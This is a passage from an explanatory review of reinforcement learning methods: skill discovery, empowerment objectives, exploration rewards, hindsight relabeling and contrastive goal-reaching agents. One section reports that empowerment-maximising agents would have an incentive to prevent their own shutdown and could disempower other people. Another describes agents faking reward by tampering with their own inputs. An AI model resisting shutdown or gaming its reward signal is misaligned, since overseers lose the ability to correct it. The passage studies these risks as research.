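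Animal behaviour provides some support for skill discovery. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic rewards and no task. DIAYN gave the best combined match to real flies' turning and the brain activity that precedes it, and its skills covered more of the variation between individual flies than the other methods did. Some other methods produced flies that never turned or turned only one way. However, a close match to real flies doesn't show that the skills are useful for tasks that people set.

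### From a repertoire to a task

The simplest way to use a repertoire is to try each skill on the new task, keep the one with the highest return and continue training it. A second policy can instead learn to switch between skills.

Successor features avoid most of that training. Suppose every reward of interest is a weighted sum of known features, r = φ·w. For the chest of drawers, three features could record the opening of the top, middle and bottom drawers. The successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy are the discounted totals of these features that it can expect, and the value of the policy for any task is then

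Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w.

A policy that opens the middle drawer in 50 steps has ψ = (0, 0.61, 0). If a new task gives a reward of 1 for opening the middle drawer and 2 for the bottom one, this policy has a value of 0.61 and an equally fast policy for the bottom drawer has a value of 1.21. The agent can therefore choose between them without running another episode. But a reward for opening the drawer quietly isn't a weighted sum of these three features, so the agent couldn't use ψ to evaluate policies for it.

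Forward-backward representations learn the features too. Let M(s, a, s′) be the discounted amount of time that a policy will spend in s′, relative to how common s′ is in the agent's stored experience. Two networks approximate M as a product, F(s, a, z)·B(s′), where z is a list of numbers that selects one policy from a large family. When someone specifies a reward, the agent computes

z = average of r(s′)B(s′) over its stored states.

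Multiplying M by the reward and averaging gives Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)·z. Before any task arrives, the agent trains the policy for each z to pick the action that maximises this product, so it can act on a new reward immediately. Researchers call this zero-shot use. Its performance is limited by the accuracy of the approximation and by the stored experience, so a robot arm that has never opened a drawer has no data from which to learn how.

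### Whether training without reward helps

The usual test is the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which Laskin and colleagues released in 2021. Agents first train without a task, then train briefly with the reward for one of twelve simulated movement and manipulation tasks. The eight methods released with the benchmark made progress but did not solve it. In 2023, Rajeswar and colleagues reported an agent that reached about 94% of the expert reference score using camera images. The agent also learned a model of its world and planned with it, so the score doesn't isolate the contribution of the intrinsic reward.

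*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) compared many of these earlier objectives by starting a standard learning algorithm from policies pretrained with different intrinsic rewards, including RND and APT. The paper attributes the benefit of its own method to a pretrained policy that often reached the goal while exploring, which gave the learner useful experience early. This kind of pretraining should help less when the task depends on something the agent rarely encounters while exploring.

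*Human-Centric Reward Design* (Du, 2023) compared people and trained agents in Crafter, a game of collecting materials and building tools. Adults and children who scored higher on entropy, information gain or empowerment consistently unlocked more of the game's achievements, but the pattern was not consistent among the agents. People probably already know which things are worth trying, and none of these objectives provides that knowledge.

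### Power as a reward

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) starts from earlier proofs that optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives. Money, access and continued operation are useful for most purposes. In an ordinary task, power is a means, and a robot arm that has opened a drawer may have no more use for it. Empowerment makes power the objective, so the agent never finishes.

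Salge and colleagues treat an empowerment of zero as equivalent to the agent's death, and note that maximising empowerment gives an agent a natural drive to avoid it. An agent that expected someone to switch it off would have the same incentive to prevent the shutdown. Salge and colleagues also describe shared environments in which one agent can increase its empowerment only by reducing another's. Worry about these effects seems well founded for a capable agent that has a long horizon and can influence people, but they don't make a grid agent with a five-step horizon dangerous.

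### Rewarding an assistant for human empowerment

One reply is to reward an assistant for the human's empowerment rather than its own. The assistant would then have a reason to give people options without guessing what they want. Some evidence suggests that people value this. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high.

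Du illustrates the idea with a robot that controls four doors. A robot that tries to infer the person's goal opens door B when the person wanted C. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. Du also tested an assistant that helped simulated pilots land a spacecraft. It improved the success rate for every type of pilot except one with delayed reactions, whose results stayed about the same.

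*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to a coding assistant. The method takes examples of human writing, finds the longest continuation whose total probability under a language model stays above a threshold, and trains the assistant to write text like that. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would write 68 words if each had a probability of 0.99, but only one if each had a probability of 0.7. It therefore writes the predictable code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. This differs from training for approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine users' long-term empowerment.

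The main objection is that influence over the world is different from the ability to get what one wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an assistant that can unlock one of two control panels for a person to use for three steps. The first panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second panel lets the person reach one of four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore unlocks the first panel.

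This case is deliberately extreme, but the mismatch also appears in random environments where every outcome is a possible goal. There, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.58 with a score that rises with goal attainment, where 1 would mean the two always ranked situations in the same order. People also sometimes want fewer easy options, such as when they ask a robot to lock a drawer.

A second objection is that an assistant may disempower people other than its user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with movable boxes. It measured how often the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did, using 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

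| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, and others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. But goal inference did worse with every set of abilities, and far worse when the assistant could freeze people, so the results don't support going back to it. Yang and colleagues suspect the empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because its calculations already treated the bystander's moves as random.

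Another experiment rewarded the assistant for the sum of the two people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each person's empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that addresses both objections. For each possible goal g, they estimate the discounted probability C(g) that a person would reach it if they tried. The person's power is

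I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

with ζ greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, which they suggest, two certain goals give 1 bit, while four goals that each succeed half the time give 0. The useless switches would add nothing, since they don't help with any goal.

The combined power of a group is P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power in bits and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, P falls to about −0.09, although the total is still 4 bits. An assistant therefore gains little by giving more power to someone who already has plenty.

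Heitzig and Potham offer theory and worked examples, and leave experiments to a companion paper. The assistant would need a list of the goals people might have and a model of how they would pursue each one, but it would not have to guess anyone's actual goal. It would give no weight to a goal missing from the list, even if someone strongly wanted it.

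## Does maximising an exploration reward produce informative exploration?

An agent with an exploration reward can explore badly because training never found the behaviour that earns the most reward, or because that behaviour is a poor way to learn about the world. Better training won't fix the second problem. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) study it in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* by assuming that the agent maximises its reward perfectly and asking what it then learns.

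### Comparing policies by what they find out

Suppose each of the chest's three drawers may or may not contain a key. One arm opens all three drawers and another opens only the middle one. The second arm's record can be reconstructed from the first's, but reconstructing the first's from the second's would require guessing what is in the top and bottom drawers. The first arm therefore explored strictly better.

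Viteri and colleagues turn this into a general test. A world Q is one possible way for the environment to respond to actions, and the agent does not know which world it is in. Running policy π for t steps produces a history of actions and observations, and K(π, t) gives the probability of each history in each world. A decoder G is a random procedure that turns one history into another without knowing the true world. The error in reproducing a target T from evidence E is

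δ(E, T) = inf_G sup_Q TV(G(E(Q)), T(Q)),

which is the smallest worst-case error that any decoder can achieve. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the only thing in doubt is whether the top drawer holds a key, a decoder with no evidence can do no better than flip a coin, and its error is 0.5.

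Policy π explores at least as well as policy ρ if, for every length n, δ(K(π, t), K(ρ, n)) approaches 0 as t grows. It explores strictly better if, also, ρ does not explore at least as well as π. π may take longer than ρ, but the condition must hold in every world.

The test applies regardless of how the evidence is later used. For any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, replacing the real history with a reproduced one lowers the best expected payoff by at most the error δ. But some environments have no best explorer. For example, if the first action reveals one of two unknown bits and makes the other permanently unavailable, no policy can reproduce both bits.

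### A machine with an alarm

The main example is a machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice to inspect or play. If it inspects, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off its display. If it plays, the display stays on and shows a coloured digit. The agent selects one of two digits by pressing a button, and the machine picks one of two colours at random. The agent knows from the start that the display works this way. In both modes, it also observes every other step whether the alarm is ringing.

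Inspecting is strictly better than playing. An agent that inspected can reproduce the history of one that played by copying the alarm observations, filling in the digits from the known rule and flipping a coin for each colour. An agent that played can't reproduce the inspection report, because after any finite period of silence the alarm could still go off later or never go off. If the agent inspects with probability s, its error in reproducing the report is (1 − s)/2, however long it watches.

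Yet three familiar rewards favour playing.

The pseudo-count bonus in this example is 1/√(N + 1), where N is how often the agent has already made the observation. A blank display and a silent alarm count as the same observation, so an inspecting agent mostly repeats one observation and its bonus shrinks quickly. It can earn at most about 20 over 100 steps. An agent that plays and keeps pressing one button sees two colours as well as the silence, and earns about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises the count reward plays if the run lasts at least 64 steps.

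*Surprise.* The prior probability that the alarm never rings is one half, and each successive delay has half the probability of the one before. At startup, the inspection report and the random picture are then equally surprising, at 2 bits each. After that, the playing agent gets another bit from the random colour at every display step, while the inspecting agent gets nothing from the blank screen. With γ = 0.99, the colours add about 50 bits in total. Playing has the higher return for every γ between 0 and 1, so making the agent more patient does not lead it to inspect.

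*Empowerment.* The agent can choose between two digits while the display is on, which gives it 1 bit of influence at every step. It has no influence while the display is off. This is the least surprising of the three results, since empowerment was never intended as an exploration reward.

### Spreading out and being recognisable

The paper tests state entropy and skill discovery in separate, smaller environments, each with two possible worlds.

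In the example for state entropy, the agent starts in one state and moves permanently to one of two others. The "test" action leads to a different state in each possible world, so it reveals which world the agent is in. The "random" action picks one of the two states by coin flip. In any one world, "test" always leads to the same state, while "random" splits the agent's time between both when averaged across runs. With γ = 0.99, state entropy is 1.07 bits for "random" and 0.08 bits for "test". The policy that maximises state entropy therefore always chooses "random" and learns nothing about which world it is in.

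The DIAYN example has two skills and three starting actions. One action reads the unknown bit, and the other two lead to states labelled 0 and 1. DIAYN rewards skills that the discriminator can distinguish by the state they reach. If both skills read the bit, they end up in the same state and the discriminator can't distinguish them, so at most one skill can read it. The agent picks each skill half the time, so it reads the bit in at most half its runs. It may never read the bit, because sending one skill to each labelled state gives the same reward.

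### Rewarding changes in belief

Information gain gives no reward for the display's random colours, because they don't change what the agent believes about the alarm. But with γ = 0.99, inspecting this machine earns only slightly more than playing, 1.96 bits against 1.91, because a playing agent also learns about the alarm by waiting. Without discounting, every policy eventually earns exactly 2 bits, so information gain gives no reason to inspect.

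Other ways of measuring a change in belief can do worse. In another example, the agent doesn't know the values of four independent bits. It can see all four at once, or see three of them one at a time and never see the fourth. The table gives the total undiscounted reward under four rules. The Brier reward sums the squared changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, the absolute reward sums the absolute values of those changes, and the Hellinger reward sums the squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities.

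| Reward | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |

The absolute reward can't exceed 2 in a single update, however much the agent learns. Each halving of the possibilities earns 1, so three halvings earn more than any single update can. The same policy also earns the most with discounting, for any γ of at least 0.9. Information gain and the Brier reward don't have this problem. On average, their steps add up to the final score minus the starting score, so splitting the evidence over more updates doesn't change the total.

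Viteri and colleagues prove that, for both rewards, any strict improvement in exploration raises the total undiscounted reward if there are finitely many worlds, actions and observations and the agent starts by giving every world a nonzero probability. The number of worlds matters because the reward averages over worlds, while the comparison of policies depends on the worst one. If the least likely world has a probability of 1% and a decoder's average error is 0.001, the decoder's error in any one world is at most 0.1. The alarm has infinitely many possible delays with ever smaller probabilities, so no such limit exists. A version of the theorem covers some infinite sets of worlds, but not this one.

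The theorem also requires undiscounted rewards, but most practical agents discount. Suppose an agent must choose permanently between learning one bit now and learning both that bit and another after 100 steps. The second choice is better exploration and earns 2 bits without discounting. With γ = 0.99, it is worth only 0.73 bits, less than the 1 bit from the first choice.

The paper also constructs a score that rises with every strict improvement in any set of worlds, by adding up the errors in reproducing a long list of possible histories. This score is more of a reference point than a usable reward, because no algorithm can compute it for every policy. A policy might wait to look until some computer program halts, so computing the score of every such policy would solve the halting problem.

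### Knowledge-seeking agents

The attraction to noise was already known. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Its forecast ξ is a weighted average of the forecasts of many theories of how the world works. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes two versions, which receive a reward of −log ξ(e) or −ξ(e) for an observation e, so they seek observations they thought unlikely. This works in a world without randomness, where an observation can surprise the agent only if it doesn't yet know how the world works. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking surprise is then the same as seeking information.

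Maximising an exploration reward can fail to produce informative exploration when the environment contains randomness. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that his original agent might watch a detuned television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced it with an agent that maximises information gain, and so gets no reward from a television it knows to be random. The new agent also avoids traps it could never leave. An agent rewarded only for correct predictions might choose such a trap, because everything there would be predictable.

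Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. The test used for the alarm is similar but has a different starting point. As Viteri and colleagues explain, the earlier guarantee covers what the agent could still do from the point it has reached, while theirs covers everything it could have done from the beginning. An agent that has chosen to see three bits one at a time can never see the fourth, so it can predict everything still open to it and yet have missed a quarter of what was available. The Hellinger and absolute rewards, which lead to this choice, also come from the 2013 paper.

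Orseau gave Muehlhauser another reason to reward knowledge. An agent can fake a reward by tampering with its own inputs, but it can't fake new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put in those inputs. Ring and Orseau studied this tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, using a "delusion box" that gives an agent direct control over what it observes. The argument works for information gain but not for surprise, because an agent that seeks surprise could connect its camera to a random number generator.

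*AIXIjs* also describes BayesExp, an agent that combines knowledge-seeking with a task. BayesExp normally maximises its expected task reward, but switches to gathering information for a while whenever the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold. If it starts with finitely many theories, including the true one, and the threshold falls gradually to zero, its performance on the task approaches the best possible. This method avoids choosing a fixed weight for the bonus, but the expected information gain is difficult to calculate outside small problems.

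### Twenty-two sets of small worlds

The examples so far were designed to show differences between the rewards. Viteri and colleagues also computed policies for 22 less tailored sets of four or eight worlds, including 15 randomly generated sets. They compared six methods: information gain, the Brier reward, a count bonus, random actions, and two objectives that directly minimise the average or the largest error in reproducing other three-step histories.

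In one test, they took the three-step policy each method had chosen and checked whether a method's longer runs could reproduce all six resulting histories. The table shows how many of the 22 sets each method succeeded on.

| Method | Four steps, error up to 0.02 | Five steps, error up to 0.02 | Five steps, error up to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Count bonus | 3 | 5 | 12 |
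| Information gain | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Brier | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Smallest average error | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Smallest largest error | 4 | 16 | 19 |

The count bonus was barely better than random actions, and information gain was only modestly better than the count bonus. The last two methods have an advantage here because they were optimised to reproduce three-step histories. On harder four-step histories, minimising the average error beat the Brier reward in 18 sets and lost in two. But the paper also tested policies that minimised the largest error while earning at least as much Brier reward as the average-error policies. These beat the average-error policies in 15 sets and did worse in six. In 21 of the 22 pairs, neither policy's history could reproduce the other's, so each had learned something the other missed.

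The researchers designed these comparisons after looking at the cases. In an earlier benchmark of ten sets, where they had fixed the test for success in advance, their objective tied with the Brier reward on five sets and lost on the other five. The study is therefore weak evidence for replacing information gain with a new objective.

### What carries over to agents that learn

Viteri and colleagues calculated the best policy for each reward instead of having agents learn from experience, and they compared single runs that began with a choice the agent couldn't undo. A real agent usually trains over many episodes. If it could restart the same alarm machine, it would probably inspect at least once by accident, and its training data would contain what the inspection revealed even if its final policy was to play. The results matter more for a robot that has one chance to look at an object before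 the object breaks or changes.

The worst-case standard also makes the loss on the alarm machine look larger than it would be in practice. After ten silent alarm checks, a playing agent that believes the stated prior assigns a probability of only about 0.1% to a later alarm. Its error is still 0.5 because the alarm could always be set for a later time than the agent has watched. But the three rewards that favour playing would still fail if the alarm made no sound and only inspection could show whether someone had set it. The agent would find the display just as attractive and would never learn whether the alarm was set.

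The tests also leave out several methods that people use. The count bonus tallied four possible observations, with no learned model of images, and the surprise rewards used exact Bayesian forecasts. The paper doesn't test random network distillation, and it makes no claim about learning progress or other prediction-error rewards. Caron and colleagues proved that the information-gain bonus fades for an agent that is learning, but they were asking whether the bonus would keep distorting the task, not whether the agent had passed up better evidence.

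The preprint dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Its authors disclose that AI systems contributed to the whole project, including the proofs and experiments. They provide machine-checked proofs, but note that these can't show whether a formula matches the published method it is meant to represent. The main negative results are simple enough to check by hand, and the ones about surprise agree with what Orseau and colleagues found in 2013. Together, the negative results are good evidence that a policy can earn the most exploration reward and still miss something it could easily have learned. It is unknown how often this happens in settings such as a game or a kitchen.

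## Rewards for reaching goals

None of the exploration rewards refers to a task. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gives the agent one, in the form of a state to reach. The policy π(a | s, g) depends on the goal g as well as the state, and the same sparse reward serves every goal:

r = 1 if the next state matches g, and 0 otherwise.

The goal usually covers only part of the state. For a robot arm operating a chest of drawers, it could specify how far open each drawer should be and leave out the arm's joint angles. When the goal is a position, coming within a set distance of it counts as reaching it.

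As with the sparse reward for the drawer, the agent may almost never earn this reward by accident. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with a string of n bits. Each episode has a random starting string and a random target, each action flips one bit, and only an exact match counts as success. Suppose the agent gets n moves. With 13 bits, it sees at most 14 of the 8,192 possible strings in an episode, so random play succeeds at most 0.17% of the time. With 50 bits, the chance is at most one in 22 trillion, and in practice every return is 0.

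A novelty bonus would not help much, because there are too many strings to visit. A reward for each matching bit would help, but only because the designer knows that the agent can correct the bits one at a time. In a maze, a similar reward for getting closer to the goal can lead an agent into a dead end.

### Hindsight experience replay

The remedy is to treat a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. Suppose the string starts as 00000, the target is 11011, and the agent makes three moves.

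| Move | String afterwards | Reward if the goal is 11011 | Reward if the goal is 01101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 2 | 01000 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip bit 5 | 01001 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip bit 3 | 01101 | 0 | 1 |

After the episode, the program picks a string that the agent did reach, here 01101. It stores a second copy of each move with that string as the goal and recalculates the rewards, so the last move now gets a reward of 1. From this copy, a network that estimates Q(s, a, g) can learn that flipping bit 3 is the right move when the string is 01001 and the goal is 01101. After many such episodes, it can learn the general rule of flipping any bit that differs from the goal, which also works for 11011.

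Changing the goal afterwards is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks, not how those actions change the string. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the agent took for some other purpose. Andrychowicz and colleagues used DQN, a standard off-policy algorithm, which solved strings of up to 13 bits without hindsight and up to 50 bits with it.

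The new goals can only be states the agent has reached, so a robot arm that never touches a drawer's handle still gets no examples of opening the drawer.

Hindsight relabeling can also make an agent overconfident when outcomes are random. Suppose a button opens one of three drawers at random, and the agent picks a drawer at random as its goal before each press. The true chance of success is one in three. In nine typical attempts, the middle drawer is the goal three times and opens in one of those three. It opens in three of the nine attempts overall, including that one, and relabeling stores each of the three as an additional success with the middle drawer as the goal. The record for that goal then has four successes in six attempts, twice the true rate.

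### Value as a probability

A slightly different reward leads to a method that doesn't have this bias:

r(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(next state = g | s, a).

It replaces the 1 for success with the probability of success on the next step, and the factor 1 − γ only changes the scale. Let p_k be the probability that the agent is at the goal k steps from now, if it takes action *a* and then follows its policy. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

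Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)(p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + …).

The weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1, so Q is a probability. If a clock has a 1 − γ chance of stopping at each step, Q is the probability that the agent is at the goal when the clock stops. In terms of the occupancy measure, Q is the discounted share of future time that the agent will spend at the goal. If states vary continuously, Q is a probability density. In *PRTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) credit this result to a 2022 paper by Eysenbach and colleagues.

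Take a corridor with the goal three steps ahead, γ = 0.9, and an agent that can stay at the goal once it arrives. If it walks straight there, p₁ and p₂ are 0 and every later p is 1, so

Q = 0.1 × (0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.9² = 0.81.

If the agent waits for a step and then walks to the goal, the value is 0.9³, or 0.729. If it first takes a step back, the value is 0.9⁴, or 0.656. An agent that walked past the goal without stopping would get 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, so this reward favours staying at the goal as well as getting there soon. Some papers also count the current state, which would lower the value of walking straight to the goal from 0.81 to 0.729 but leave the order of the actions the same.

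In practice, an agent can estimate a probability from its past episodes without needing anyone to score them.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Contrastive reinforcement learning (Eysenbach et al., 2022) makes this estimate by measuring how well a state and an action match a goal. It trains one encoder network to turn the state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another to turn the goal into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The critic's score, f(s, a, g), measures how well the two lists agree, using either their dot product, φ(s, a)·ψ(g), or the negative distance between them, −‖φ(s, a) − ψ(g)‖.

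The training examples come from stored episodes. The program picks a state and action, draws a delay k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, and takes the state k steps later in the same episode as the goal. This is a positive pair. With γ = 0.99, the delay averages 100 steps. The program collects N positive pairs in a batch, and matching a goal with the state and action from any other pair gives a negative pair. For each goal, the critic has to pick out the state and action that led to it:

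L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sⱼ, aⱼ, gᵢ)].

Suppose the batch has four pairs. If the true match scores −1 and the other three score −3, the critic gives the true match a probability of 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If all four have the same score, the probability is 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. Training moves φ and ψ closer together when the state and action lead to the goal, and farther apart when they don't.

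Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, give the score that minimises this loss:

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)] − log C(g).

Here p(g | s, a) is the discounted probability from the previous section, p(g) measures how common the goal is among the sampled future states, and C(g) depends only on the goal. For a given goal, the action with the highest score is therefore the one most likely to lead there. In the corridor, if the goal makes up a tenth of the sampled future states and C(g) is 1, the scores are 2.09 for stepping forward, 1.99 for waiting and 1.88 for stepping back. Each wasted step lowers the score by 0.105. The policy learns by adjusting its actions to raise the score.

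This procedure never has to compute the reward that the theory assumes, because the order of events in each episode shows which pairs match. The critic also handles random outcomes. After the agent presses the random button, each drawer is the positive example a third of the time, so the critic learns the correct probability. Someone still has to supply the goal and decide which parts of the state count.

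The critic estimates how likely the agent was to reach the goal under the policies that produced the stored episodes, which may have been pursuing other goals. It doesn't estimate how quickly the agent could get there if it tried, so the estimate is only a starting point for improving the policy and collecting better episodes. Many implementations also reverse the task and train the critic to pick which of N goals followed a given state and action. Zhang and colleagues show that the optimal score then contains an unknown term that doesn't depend on the goal. That term can depend on the action, so the score alone is no longer guaranteed to rank actions correctly. In practice, a penalty in the loss can keep the term small. *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) describes a third version that classifies each pair as a match or not, which leaves no unknown term at its optimum.

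### Deeper networks

Most networks in reinforcement learning have two to five layers, and earlier attempts to add more helped little or not at all. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that contrastive agents can benefit greatly from more layers. They used known techniques to stabilise training, mainly residual connections, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. They trained agents on ten simulated tasks without rewards or demonstrations. For eight of the tasks, the table gives the average number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near the goal. The "ant" is a four-legged robot.

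| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Arm, hard bin picking | 38 | 219 |

The ratios can be misleading. The humanoid in the big maze improved by a factor of more than 1,000 only because it started near zero, and it still spent just 6% of its time near the goal.

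Performance often jumped at a particular network depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked upright. In the U-shaped maze, an agent with 256 layers learned to fold forward and lever itself over the wall, which was allowed because the goal specified only a position.

Only the results from the U-shaped humanoid maze support the 1,000 layers in the paper's title. Performance there kept improving as the two encoders grew to 1,024 layers. The policy network stayed at 512 layers because its training became unstable at 1,024. Training took about 134 hours, compared with 3 hours for networks with 4 layers.

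Part of the benefit of deeper networks comes from representing the route to the goal more accurately. In the U4 maze, the agent first has to move away from the goal. The 4-layer critic gave high scores to places near the goal in a straight line, even on the wrong side of a wall, while the 64-layer critic's scores followed the corridor. In another test, the agent trained only on starts and goals up to 3 units apart and was then tested on goals up to 6 units away. With 4 layers, it reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away, and with 64 it sometimes reached the farthest.

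Deeper networks also collect better data. Wang and colleagues had one agent gather experience while a deep and a shallow learner trained on the same data. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent's network was deep. Both learners did badly when the collecting agent's network was shallow, because a deep learner can't make up for experience missing from the data.

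The gains depend heavily on the algorithm. Standard methods, including two that used hindsight, gained nothing from more than four layers. With 64 layers, the contrastive agent beat all the other methods on eight of the ten tasks, but it did not beat SAC, a standard off-policy algorithm, on the two humanoid mazes. Depth also did not help when the agent learned from a fixed set of stored episodes, and performance fell sharply between 4 and 64 layers in two of the three environments tested this way. This fits the idea that much of the gain comes from better exploration, though it could also mean that deep networks overfit a fixed dataset.

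### Exploring with a single goal

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach reported in 2024 that a contrastive agent can learn a hard task without practicing on easier goals, while always pursuing the same distant goal. Their robot arms learned useful manipulation skills before succeeding once, with no exploration bonus, demonstrations or intermediate goals.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explain this as the effect of a hidden reward. Suppose training has made φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the states that follow. The policy's score, φ(s, a)·ψ(g), is then the average of

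r(s) = ψ(s)·ψ(g)

over those future states. The policy is therefore maximising a dense reward for visiting states that resemble the goal, as judged by the encoder. This reward changes during training.

At first, the encoder can't tell states apart, so it represents every state as similar to the goal. The contrastive loss then favours differences that help predict which state follows which. All the visited states share the similarity to the goal, so it doesn't help with this prediction. Each state's vector has a fixed length of 1, so training removes the similarity to make room for more useful features. Under simplifying assumptions, including a fixed goal representation, Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the similarity of visited states to the goal falls to 0.

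In a house with four rooms, for example, every state might start with a similarity of 0.9. Once the agent has searched the first room, the similarity there is close to 0. A plan that stays in that room is then worth about 0, while one that spends 60% of its discounted future in the unsearched rooms is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the agent moves on. When it finds the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for every state along the route, and the similarity of those states rises again.

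Classic exploration algorithms work in a similar way. R-MAX, for example, assumes that every unfamiliar state gives the highest possible reward until the agent has tried it. The training therefore has much the same effect as an exploration bonus, although there is no bonus in the code. Unlike the bonuses described earlier, this effect needs no weight to balance it against the task.

The experiments support this account. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three places, Bastankhah and colleagues used a table with a list of numbers for each state instead of a neural network. Before the first success, the states the agent visited most became the least similar to the goal. Afterwards, the relationship reversed. The agent needed about 100 times as much experience when the table stored a separate similarity for every pair of states. The exploration therefore seems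 to come from compressing many states into short lists of numbers, not from using neural networks.

They also changed the encoder's output directly. In a maze with four rooms, they gave one patch of floor the same representation as the goal. The agent visited the patch far more often, and frequently detoured through it even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, −ψ(g), the agent avoided the room and found another route. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because they show that the similarity drives the behaviour.

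The tests used simple mazes and a small puzzle, so it is less certain that the same process explains the robot arm results. There is no proof of how much experience the method needs, and in the worst case it could have to search every state. In a harder test, Park and colleagues set the goal at the far end of two ant mazes and tried six methods. Only three ever reached it, including ordinary contrastive learning, but a version that plans intermediate steps did better.

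### Goals and hand-written rewards

Researchers had mostly compared contrastive agents with agents that received sparse rewards. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared them with agents that received rewards designers had written for each task. Its method builds on PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, which learns only from episodes that the current policy just produced.

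PPO makes an action more likely if it is better than the policy's average action in the same state. The contrastive version uses the critic to get both the action's score and the average score. In the corridor, with the three actions equally likely, the average score is 1.99, so stepping forward scores 0.105 above average and stepping back 0.105 below. The program can compute this average exactly when there are only a few possible actions, but it has to estimate it from a sample when movements are continuous.

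Across 18 tasks, the new contrastive method matched or beat PPO with the designers' rewards on 12 and significantly outperformed earlier contrastive methods on 14. It did best with discrete actions, such as moving one square on a grid. PPO with the designers' rewards did better with continuous actions. In one game, agents have to draw paths to their targets without crossing each other. On a 5-by-5 grid with 3 agents, both methods won about 91% of episodes. On a 10-by-10 grid with 10 agents, the new method won 46.2% and PPO won 39.3%. On a 15-by-15 grid with 23 agents, the new method won 10.7% and PPO won 0.6%.

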